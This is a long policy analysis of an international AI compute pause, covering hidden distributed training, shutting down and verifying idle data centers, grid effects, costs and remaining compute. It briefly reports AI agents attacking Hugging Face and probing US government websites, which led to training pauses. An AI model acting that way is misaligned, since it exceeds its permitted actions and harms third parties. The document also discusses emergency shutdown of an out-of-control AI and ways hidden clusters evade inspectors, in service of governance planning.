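The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts small clusters working on one job as a single cluster, so a network of them would break its rules. This would be hard to prove, because inspectors who found one cluster would see only a legal number of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this problem through a review of the research on distributed training and a simulator built to extend published results to networks much larger than anyone has tried.

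The size of the problem depends heavily on the registration threshold. The table applies the formula for extra computation to a two-year run across clusters just below each threshold.

| Registration line | Clusters for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Clusters for a run of 5×10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 24 | 430 |
| 16 H100e | 4,100 | 73,000 |

With the higher registration threshold, 24 unregistered rooms could repeat one of the largest runs of 2025. Together they would have only 24,000 H100e, so even a 99 percent cut would leave enough compute for them. With the lower threshold, the larger run would need about 1.2 million H100e, because so much of the computation would be wasted. Most guesses of how much anyone could hide are no higher than that. The figure of 73,000 clusters is a wild extrapolation from experiments with eight machines, but 24 rooms isn't far beyond what those experiments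 tested.

This is the best argument against a threshold of 1,000 H100e. A government could answer it partly by keeping the threshold high for counting compute while still requiring small data centers to declare any joint training. A secret network would ignore that requirement, though honest owners would comply.

MIRI's main proposal is the 1,280 GB memory limit that is now in the draft treaty. Limiting a cluster's memory means it can use fewer chips, which makes distributed training less efficient. According to MIRI, the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and require five times as many clusters. The equivalent memory limit for a threshold of 1,000 H100e would be 80,000 GB.

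*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if this isn't enough. They could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent operator might be able to disguise it, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. That link would carry enough text to serve users but not the updates needed for distributed training. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not need to see the owner's code. This would work for declared clusters that stay on during a pause, but not for undeclared ones.

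MIRI expects an undeclared network's size to help expose it. The network would need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to set up and repair each site and could report it, and an inspection of one site might lead to the others.

The argument that someone would report the network is persuasive at that size. If the network has 20,000 sites and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being reported, the chance of at least one report in two years is about 98 percent. MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. But the argument is much weaker with a line at 1,000 H100e, because 24 sites would have less than a 1 percent chance of a report in two years on the same assumptions.

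### Volunteers and secret states

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training a model across several of its own data centers from a community pooling its hardware over the internet. The two call for different responses, and a secret state project would look more like the first.

A volunteer network has to be public to attract volunteers, so anyone can join it, including an inspector. The blockchain behind Covenant-72B also provides a rough count of participants. Such networks have points where a government could intervene. Participants in the Covenant-72B run, for example, exchanged their updates through storage at a single company, Cloudflare, and joined because they were paid. But these networks have no single owner who could be ordered to stop, and their participants may live in many countries. Completely shutting down a network whose participants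 are determined to continue could require the kind of control over home computers that Buterin wanted to avoid. For a pause, it would probably be enough to keep AI chips out of these networks and tolerate what gamers can contribute.

A state can buy AI chips, put them in a few buildings and lease fast cables between them, so it doesn't need volunteers or their home connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which would take about 11 million H100e at today's density. A secret project would be far smaller, and the best protection against it is still to count chips at the factory. Monitoring internet traffic to find volunteers would help little, because a state could run the whole project on its own cables.

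## How would registered data centers be switched off and kept off?

Owners who had agreed to stop could probably turn off most registered AI compute within a few days. Technicians would have to shut down and disconnect the servers inside each building. If a government only cut the power lines, the data center would switch to its own generators and keep computing. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the servers stay disconnected. The shutdowns would have to be staggered, because suddenly losing tens of gigawatts of demand could destabilize the grid.

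### From the order to a dark hall

Training is the easiest work to stop. Hardware fails so often that developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a run. At 16 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is 16 TB, which a storage system writing 100 GB per second can save in under three minutes.

Customers who rely on finished models need more notice, because they have to move to an exempt site or find another way to do the work. Moving their data could take too long, since sending 100 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about three months. But storage servers don't contain AI chips, so owners could leave the data in place and keep those servers on. A long notice period also gives developers time to finish their runs and owners time to move chips, so governments should choose the exempt services well before a pause.

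Technicians would stop accepting new jobs, let running ones save their work, shut down the servers and open the circuit breakers that feed the racks. The cooling has to run a little longer to remove the remaining heat. After that, the hall needs only fire detection, security and enough ventilation to keep out damp. Liquid-cooled racks need more care because technicians have to either drain the coolant or keep treating it to prevent corrosion.

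If an AI were out of control, operators could skip most of these steps and immediately open the breakers between the backup batteries and the racks. Opening only the breakers upstream of the batteries would leave the chips running on battery power. Operators would lose the work done since the last checkpoint and might damage some equipment.

### Power off, chips out or load capped

An owner could cut the power to the AI halls, remove the chips and seal them in storage, or leave the chips on but limit their use. The times in the table are rough guesses, since nobody appears to have tried any of these on a large scale.

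| Method | Time to carry out | Time to reverse | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the AI halls | Hours to days | Weeks | Fairly easy |
| Remove and seal the chips | Months | Months | Easy once the chips are in storage |
| Cap the load | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Hard |

Removing the chips gives the strongest assurance that a data center stays off, but it is a huge job. The AI chips now in operation would fill about 180,000 of Nvidia's newer racks, each weighing more than a ton. Chips are also easier to divert when they are on trucks than when they are installed in a building that inspectors are watching.

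A capped load lets the owner restart quickly, but a limit on a site's total power can allow more computing than intended. Suppose a server draws 20 percent of its maximum power when idle, and the owner is allowed to use 10 percent of the site's compute. With every server on, the site would need about 28 percent of its full power. But the owner could use that power to run 28 percent of the servers at full speed with the rest turned off, which would provide 28 percent of the compute. The limit would therefore have to apply to each rack, or the owner would have to turn most racks off completely.

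Cutting the power and leaving the chips in place is probably the best choice for large sites. Removing the chips makes more sense for small clusters that inspectors can't visit often.

### Checking that a site is idle

A large site can't run without cooling, so analysts can check satellite images for turning fans and water vapor, as Epoch's analysts did at Huawei's Horinger campus. Cooling equipment is a poor guide to exactly how much compute is running, but to confirm that a site is idle, analysts would only need to see that the fans had stopped.

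Power meters can detect much smaller violations. If inspectors know how much electricity a site needs for lighting, pumps and other permitted uses, then:

*largest undeclared use in H100e = (metered power − permitted power) ÷ power per H100e*

At today's largest sites, one H100e needs about 1.1 kW including cooling. An unexplained draw of 100 kW could therefore run about 90 H100e, far below a registration threshold of 1,000. The meters have to cover every power supply, including the backup generators. Those generators need occasional test runs even during a pause, and the owner would have to announce each test.

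Seals on the breakers would show whether anyone had reconnected the racks, and cameras could cover the doors and the electrical rooms. Inspectors would still need to visit, because someone could tamper with a power meter or run a cable around it. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, or roughly 1,000 for the 99 data centers on Epoch's list. Smaller sites would have to rely on seals and surprise visits.

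Rival governments would also need to agree on who may break a seal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through monitoring equipment. Restarting a data center could work similarly, with locks that open only when inspectors from both sides are present.

### Sites that AI chips share with ordinary computing

Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio is a mixed site that would be fairly easy to switch off in part. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers, describes five buildings that opened between 2020 and 2023, newer ones designed for AI, and tents that run on off-grid gas turbines. Once inspectors had confirmed where the AI chips were, Meta could turn off the buildings that held them and leave the others running.

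Confirming that AI servers are off is harder when they stand in the same hall as ordinary servers. The two may share cooling, power and a network, so the fans keep turning and the power meter never drops to zero. Suppose a building has 60 MW of AI servers and 40 MW of ordinary ones. After the AI servers stop, it should still draw about 48 MW, including cooling. If ordinary use and the weather make that figure vary by 5 percent, or 2.4 MW, about 2,200 H100e could run without showing up in the meter readings.

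The owner could install a separate meter and breaker for each row of racks and unplug the AI racks from the network. Where the wiring makes that impractical, moving the ordinary servers to another building might be cheaper than disputing the meter readings. An exempt cluster creates the same problem as the ordinary servers, because it needs cooling and network links that inspectors would otherwise expect to find off.

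### What verification engineers had built by 2026

Most engineers in this field are trying to prove what running chips are doing, which is harder than keeping chips off. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two projects from the summer of 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. In the pilot, devices record the data that enters and leaves the rack, and other computers repeat some of the work to check that it matches what the owner declared. Amodo was also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a rack's memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, had put monitoring equipment on H100 servers and let a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures too.

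The field of checking AI systems without full access to them is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting on the subject in May drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warned that owners could probably get around the technical methods until much more research was done.

A shutdown doesn't depend on that research. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean turning data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, while better tools would let the data centers turn back on. He says he isn't an expert, but this fits the equipment available, since meters, seals and cameras are ordinary products. But none of the projects above tested whether outsiders could confirm that a large data center had stayed idle for months.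 Such a trial would be fairly cheap at a site due for refurbishment.

### Taking tens of gigawatts off the grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. If a large load disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, which raises the grid's voltage and pushes its frequency above the normal 60 Hz (50 Hz in Europe and China).

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load in Virginia dropped off the grid. A failed part on a transmission line had caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centers at 60. Their own equipment, not a utility, had switched them to backup power, in many cases because it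 counted three dips within a minute. The loss of load raised the grid's frequency to 60.047 Hz and its voltage to 7 percent above normal, so operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger event followed in the same area on July 22, 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported that one faulty line led data centers with 2,970 MW of load to disconnect. The resulting voltage rise caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to restore the balance. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

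A compute pause would involve much more power. The roughly 33 million H100e in operation would need about 36 GW, including cooling, if they all used as much power per H100e as today's largest sites. Older chips need more power for the same compute, so a 90 percent cut would probably remove between 30 and 40 GW of demand worldwide, about 25 GW of it in the United States.

The two events give a rough idea of what would happen if too much data center load stopped at once. In 2024 the frequency rose by 1 millihertz for every 32 MW lost, and in 2026 for every 41 MW. At those rates, losing 15 GW of load at once on the eastern grid would raise the frequency by about 0.4 to 0.5 Hz, four or five times as much as in 2026. Some power plants might then disconnect to protect themselves, and voltage problems could arise even sooner because data centers are concentrated in a few places.

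A staged shutdown avoids this:

*time needed = total load ÷ size of each step × time between steps*

If operators removed 500 MW at a time, a third of the 2024 loss, and waited 15 minutes between steps, disconnecting all 25 GW in sequence would take 12.5 hours. Colossus 2 alone would take three steps. Several regions could work in parallel, and the operators would know in advance which power plants to turn down. So the grid is a reason to plan the shutdown carefully, but it would delay the shutdown by less than a day.

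Grid operators would need to know whom to call and how quickly each site can reduce its load. NERC has drafted rules to register the owners and operators of large computing sites. Wharton puts the threshold at 50 MW, while Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* puts it at 20 MW, so it may still change. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect data on how quickly data centers can ramp up and down. Federal regulators ordered NERC to submit the first standards by December 31, 2026.

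### Sites with their own gas turbines

A utility's records can't show whether a site that makes its own electricity is idle. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale* reports that Colossus 2 started up on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview found that Amazon plans a 7.65 GW gas plant for a campus in West Texas. At today's computing power per watt, that plant could supply around 7 million H100e, about a fifth of the compute now operating worldwide.

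Inspectors would have to meter each generator's output or the gas going into it. They could also look for undeclared generators. In New Jersey, a drone revealed 62 unpermitted gas generators at a DataOne data center, which led to a $1.1 million fine, according to Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*.

Off-grid sites also have to shut down more gradually relative to their size, because they have no neighboring power plants to absorb the change in load. The 2026 event removed less than 4 percent of PJM's load, while turning off 100 MW of servers on a site with ten 30 MW turbines removes a third of the site's load. The owner would have to turn off servers and turbines together, a small block at a time, perhaps with batteries to smooth the steps.

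### Restarting after two years

Chips that are off and dry should wear very little. The equipment around them may deteriorate more, as backup batteries age, seals leak and coolant corrodes metal. There seems to be no public record of anyone restarting a large AI cluster after two years switched off, so the failure rate is unknown.

Even a low failure rate at restart would cause a lot of work. If 2 percent of chips failed to restart, the chance that every chip in a rack of 72 worked would be 0.98^72, or about 23 percent, so more than three-quarters of the racks would need a repair. A site with 48,000 chips would need 960 replacements while every other owner was also ordering parts. Starting a few racks every month would reveal problems earlier, but inspectors would have to supervise each test.

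Sites that kept their chips in place might be mostly running again within weeks. If owners had removed the chips, restarting would be more like a new installation, which Epoch assumes takes three months, and longer if everyone did it at once.

The load also has to return gradually. NERC warned after the 2024 event that uncontrolled reconnection could cause further problems, and some backup systems have to be switched back to the grid by hand. The same 500 MW steps would bring 25 GW back in half a day if the power plants were still available. After two years, some plants might have closed or found other customers.

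### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

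OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company set no date for resuming in that statement and expected to have to pause again as AI develops. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered evaluations and any use of tools by the most capable models.

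These pauses suggest that a developer can stop important training quickly when it wants to. But the companies chose what to stop and when to resume, and there is no public sign that outsiders checked whether the runs had ended. Satellite images or power readings would have done little to confirm it, because the same chips could have kept serving customers or running other experiments.

They were also much smaller than a compute pause. If OpenAI's compute grew as forecast, it had access to about 4.8 million H100e in September 2026. Turning off all of those chips would have cut the world's operating AI compute by only about 15 percent.

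## What would idling the registered compute cost?

If 90 percent of the world's AI compute sat idle, its owners would lose roughly $145 billion a year as their servers lost value, after subtracting what they would save on electricity. Customers would have paid more than that to use the servers, perhaps $370 billion a year. Stock markets could fall by trillions of dollars, but much of that fall would reflect investors expecting the same lost income, so adding these figures together would count some losses twice.

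### One gigawatt for one year

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. Epoch AI had put the total at $44 billion in November 2025. The building outlasts the servers, so most of what an owner loses during a pause is in the hardware. If servers last five years and lose value evenly:

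*yearly loss = purchase price ÷ service life = $26 billion ÷ 5 = $5.2 billion*

The owner would save on electricity. Epoch AI has modeled a typical 1 GW American site that runs at 71 percent of capacity, uses 14 percent extra power for cooling and other overhead, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year. Saving that amount would reduce the net loss to $4.6 billion.

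That saving is small because electricity is only about 7 percent of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion, which also includes the building, staff, taxes and a return on the money invested. Even with some savings on maintenance, an idle site would cost its owner nearly as much as a running one.

The service life of AI hardware is in dispute. Hyperscalers write it off over five or six years, but according to Fortune (2026), an analyst named Brightman argues that it loses its economic value in about three. By his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year. If chips earn most of their money early, a pause would hurt the owners of new ones most. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry also favors a life of two to three years, which he thinks would cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by over $176 billion over several years. Nvidia replied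 that its customers get four to six years of use.

All these lifetimes assume that better chips keep coming out. An idle chip loses value mostly because newer ones outclass it. If the price of a given amount of performance keeps falling 30 percent a year, $26 billion of new servers would be worth about $13 billion after two idle years. If governments also stopped chip production, few new chips would compete with the old ones, and owners would mainly lose the return on their investment. In that case, $5.2 billion a year is probably too high an estimate.

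The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* reaches a similar figure using a different method. It estimates that opening a 100 MW American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or about $5 billion per gigawatt.

### Scaling up to the world

The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.7 GW of IT power and about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies around 35 GW of IT power worldwide. Counting chip sales gives a similar figure. Epoch calculates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling. Chips that have started running since then would need about 14 GW more. Without cooling and other overhead, the total is about 34 GW.

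A 90 percent cut would therefore idle about 31.5 GW.

| Service life of the servers | Value lost per year | After saved electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $273 billion | $254 billion |
| 5 years | $164 billion | $145 billion |
| 6 years | $137 billion | $118 billion |
| 7 years | $117 billion | $98 billion |

The interval around Epoch's coverage figure is wide, so the five-year estimate could be from about $80 billion to $220 billion. The table also leaves out the roughly 9 million H100e that manufacturers have delivered but nobody has switched on. At Epoch's prices, these cost about $210 billion and would lose another $42 billion in value a year.

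### Rent, revenue and services

Depreciation reflects what owners paid for the chips, which may be much less than the chips are worth to their users, so rents are a better guide to the cost of idling them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its compute quadruples steadily over the year, it will use an average of 3.8 million H100e and pay about $13,000 a year for each, or $1.50 an hour. At that price, 90 percent of the compute now operating would rent for about $390 billion a year, or $370 billion after subtracting the cost of the electricity saved by idling it.

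The rent has to cover the servers' depreciation, so the $370 billion already includes the $145 billion. Developers' revenue also overlaps with the rent. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, and Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic's compute bill was rising to about $6 billion a quarter. Adding Anthropic's lost revenue to its cloud providers' lost rent would count around $24 billion a year twice.

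Users would lose more than they currently pay, since most wouldn't buy a service worth less to them than its price. To use invented numbers, if ten million programmers each produced $100,000 of software a year and lost a tenth of that output, the loss would be $100 billion a year, part of which is already counted in subscription fees. Translation would become slower and more expensive, although human translators would get some of their work back.

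The cost of idling search, advertising and recommendation systems is harder to estimate. The five leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran other services. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's compute went to choosing posts and ads in mid-2025. Meta could run simpler models on ordinary processors instead, but it would probably choose posts and ads less well. Some advertisers would then move to television or other websites, which would gain part of what Meta lost.

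The chips left running would become very valuable. Tight supply alone has raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30 percent this year. After a 90 percent cut, exempt owners could charge far more unless governments controlled prices, and their profits would come at their customers' expense. A pause that exempted inference would avoid many of these losses.

About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, and the point of the pause is to stop much of that. Its cost would be later progress. If a pause simply delays every gain from AI by the same amount of time:

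*output forgone = eventual yearly gain × length of the delay*

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to the economy. Wachter cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In a US economy of about $30 trillion, a two-year delay would then cost about $420 billion. Wachter instead calculates how much growth would justify companies' investment in AI, and gets a rare boom in which productivity rises about 2.7-fold. Delaying that boom by two years would cost about $100 trillion. This method assumes that the investors' judgment is sound.

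### Construction and debt

A pause would probably also stop most construction, because few companies would buy chips they weren't allowed to run. Investment in data centers, computer hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That includes ordinary computing, which was already about 0.7 percent before the AI boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) estimates the AI part at about 0.8 percent, or $240 billion a year. Epoch AI attributed all growth above the pre-2023 trend in computer spending to AI, so the estimate may include some unrelated equipment.

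GDP would fall by less than that, since much of the hardware is imported. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the same quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, but imports canceled part of it (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Klein also thinks the boom contributes much less to growth than its size suggests (*The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, 2026). The losses would be larger in countries that sell the equipment. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, make roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM (Federal Reserve, 2026).

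Canceling investment isn't a loss in itself for the buyers, because they keep the money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the year. Amazon invested $42.4 billion more over twelve months than its business generated in cash, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, so it would probably have more cash at first if it stopped building. Chipmakers and builders would lose the sales, and the economy would lose whatever they could have produced until their workers and factories were put to other use.

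Debt spreads the losses to people who own no chips. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. At 7 percent, the interest would be about $15 billion a year, which they could afford. Smaller cloud companies are more fragile. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5 percent after hours in October, when Microsoft said some of its suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. Investors were already worried that lenders might cut back.

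*After the AI Crash* (2026) warns about debts that outsiders can't see and about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. A failure in such a chain could spread quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) also warns that idle data centers and chips could set off a wider financial crisis. Both works are about a market crash, but a pause could hit the same lenders.

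### A published estimate of the market losses

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by an investor worried about his own portfolio, models a two-year international pause starting in 2028. He assumes the pause would cut spending on training by 90 percent and slow AI progress fivefold, while cheaper compute would encourage more inference. He estimates revenue, growth and interest rates with and without the pause, and uses the differences to calculate its effect on share prices.

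| Sector | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Semiconductors | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Hyperscalers | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The immediate loss would be $20 trillion. The index would fall by 18.9 to 35.9 percent, depending on how important the investor assumes AI is to growth and training is to AI.

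This estimate mostly reflects what happens after the pause. Shortening the pause to one year hardly changes the result (27.5 percent), because regulation in the model then holds AI to half its unrestricted rate of improvement. The industry loses about $1.8 trillion of revenue in the two pause years, which is about 0.3 percent of the more than $540 trillion it loses through 2040, before discounting. In the baseline, the economy is also growing 30 percent a year by 2040. The model's summary lists an AI market loss of $840 trillion, more than ten times the value of all the companies in its own table.

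When *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* appeared on LessWrong, one reader also objected that the stock market isn't the economy and that money leaving AI would move to the next-best industry. But the paper models a pause in which inference continues, so Buterin's cut would do more damage during the pause years.

Markets can absorb some very large losses. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026, after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled. A fall of $20 trillion would be forty times larger and would hit nearly every company at once.

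| Item | Size | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost value of idle servers | $145 billion a year | Already in lost rent |
| Lost rent | $370 billion a year | Yearly loss |
| Delivered chips that stay off | $42 billion a year | Yearly loss, on top of rent |
| Fall in share prices | $20 trillion in one model | One-off, overlaps with lost income |
| Higher profits for exempt owners | Unknown | Transfer from their customers |

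### Who would pay, and could governments compensate them?

Hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so they and their shareholders, including pension funds, would bear about $100 billion of the $145 billion cost. Contracts could shift much of that loss to their customers. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has $578 billion in unfulfilled orders. Amazon would bear the loss if a pause let customers cancel, but otherwise customers would pay for machines they couldn't use. The total is the same either way, but a startup might go bankrupt from a loss that Amazon would survive.

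Governments could pay owners for the lost value of their idle servers. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and compensating the owners would cost about $110 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of US GDP. Compensation would shift the loss to taxpayers, not remove it, but it could weaken opposition from the companies with the most power to block a pause. If governments paid only for registered chips, owners would also have a reason to declare them.

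Owners might claim these payments for broken chips, so a government could have inspectors test a sample. A promise of full compensation could also encourage developers to build even more before a pause. To discourage this, the government could exclude chips bought after a certain date. Taxpayers might still resent paying the companies whose work had made the pause necessary.

Governments could ask lenders to extend their loans by the length of the pause, which would cost the public less than paying off the debt. *After the AI Crash* suggests that the government turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. That cloud would have to stay mostly off during a pause, but the government would not have to negotiate with private owners.

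Idling the chips in phases, oldest first, would save only a limited amount. The oldest chips are cheap to idle because owners have already written off much of their cost. But the stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so chips more than two years old provide only about 9 percent of the world's compute, and a 90 percent cut would have to include almost all the newer ones.

### Too expensive, or cheap insurance?

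Opponents can argue that no government would accept such losses. Koopman and Frazier's *The problem with pausing data centers* argues that limiting computing doesn't provide time to make AI safer and puts politicians in charge of rationing progress. The paper is about a halt to construction, but its objection applies even more to a compute pause. Cost would make a pause politically impossible only if governments cared more about visible financial losses than about a danger that may never materialize, compensation failed to win over those who lost money, and fear of AI stayed weak. The investor behind the market model expects only "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and strong opposing pressure from voters who have lost jobs.

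*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium is in a country's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough. As evidence that governments are moving in that direction, it cites expert warnings, new public institutions and polls. In one poll, about 60 percent supported a six-month pause, though supporting a pause in a poll is much easier than paying for it.

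Supporters see the cost as insurance against a catastrophe. Gilson (2026) reports that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, and that his numbers are very large. The basic reasoning fits in one line:

*break-even reduction in risk = cost of the pause ÷ value of the lives at stake*

American regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3,400 trillion. The table compares this with the cost of a two-year pause, ignoring everyone outside the United States.

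| What the pause is assumed to cost | Amount | Break-even reduction in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rent and delivered chips that stay off | $0.8 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |
| The modeled fall in share prices | $20 trillion | 0.6 percentage points |
| A two-year delay to a 2.7-fold boom | $100 trillion | 3 percentage points |

The method works less well for large risks, because nobody could pay $3,400 trillion, which is more than a century of US output. Still, a person who thinks a pause would cut the chance of human extinction by five percentage points should favor it at any of these prices, while someone who thinks it would cut the chance by one in a million should reject it even at the lowest.

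So most of the disagreement is about whether a pause would reduce the risk, and by how much. A pause might even increase the risk. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer that pauses is exposed to the dangers of its current AI for longer. If its compute keeps growing during the pause, it then rushes through the next stages. In this model, a pause lowers the risk if it starts early enough and raises it if it starts after month 12.8. Turning most chips off should reduce the danger from existing AI, and halting chip production would limit the rush afterward, at a further cost to chipmakers.

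The insurance argument also holds only if the pause ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that governments and scientists quickly lifted some moratoriums, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, while others became permanent bans. If the chips were never turned back on, the world would lose data centers worth up to $1.2 trillion at replacement cost, along with everything AI might have produced.

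Scher and colleagues reject waiting for clearer evidence before stopping, because researchers can't reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. In Buterin's version, the pause would start only after such evidence appeared, which lowers its expected cost but risks starting it too late. Using it would cost $0.8 trillion in lost rent and idle deliveries, so if there is a 20 percent chance that the world ever does, the expected cost is about $160 billion. Preparing for it costs much less. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's more ambitious checks on running chips would require single-digit billions of dollars for initial hardware and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data center, or $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt.

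## What would keep running during a pause?

A 90 percent cut would have left about 4.2 million H100e running in September 2026, nearly as much as OpenAI probably used at the time. If governments reserved those chips for serving customers, more than a billion people could keep using today's AI. But a single developer with all of them could train a frontier model in weeks. No cut in industrial compute would stop people from running and modifying models whose weights are already public.

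### Who gets the last tenth?

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a tenth was about 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million at the time, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI, the world's largest AI developer, could therefore have continued much as before if governments had let it use the entire remaining tenth.

OpenAI's compute has since grown faster than the world's. If it grew as forecast, OpenAI had about 4.8 million H100e in September 2026, slightly more than a 90 percent cut in the world's stock would have left. A 99 percent cut would have left 420,000, a little more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

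Training one frontier model takes far less compute than would remain after a 90 percent cut. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100e, or 6 percent of the remainder.

The next table shows how long OpenAI would need for a run of 5×10^27 FLOP, the earlier guess at the size of today's largest runs, if it used all its remaining compute for training.

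| Who uses the remaining chips | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Every user keeps an equal percentage | 200 days | 5.5 years |
| OpenAI rents all of them | 23 days | 230 days |
| Only services for customers | No run | No run |

Ordering every owner to idle 90 percent of its chips wouldn't produce the first row, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and cloud companies could rent the chips they kept running to whoever paid the most. This already happens on a smaller scale. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A register for a pause would therefore have to record who uses the chips that stay on, as well as who owns them.

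### Most AI compute isn't at the frontier

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 38 percent of the 16 million then operating. The share would be about half if new chips took six months to install instead of three. Epoch AI itself concludes that the five probably had less than half.

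The rest went to smaller AI developers, people running open models, recommendation systems, image generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics. A uniform 90 percent cut would apply to all of them, including users who have nothing to do with the danger. But governments couldn't reach 90 percent if they spared all of them, because turning off every chip the five frontier developers use would cut the world's operating compute by only about 38 percent.

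Stopping only the dangerous work would idle even less compute. If all five companies used half their compute for research and half for customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, stopping all the research would idle about 19 percent of the world's operating compute. If they instead used 66 percent for capabilities work, as in one of Larsen and Dean's examples, stopping that work would idle 25 percent. A rule aimed at frontier research could therefore, in principle, leave three-quarters of the chips running, but it would be difficult to know what each chip is doing.

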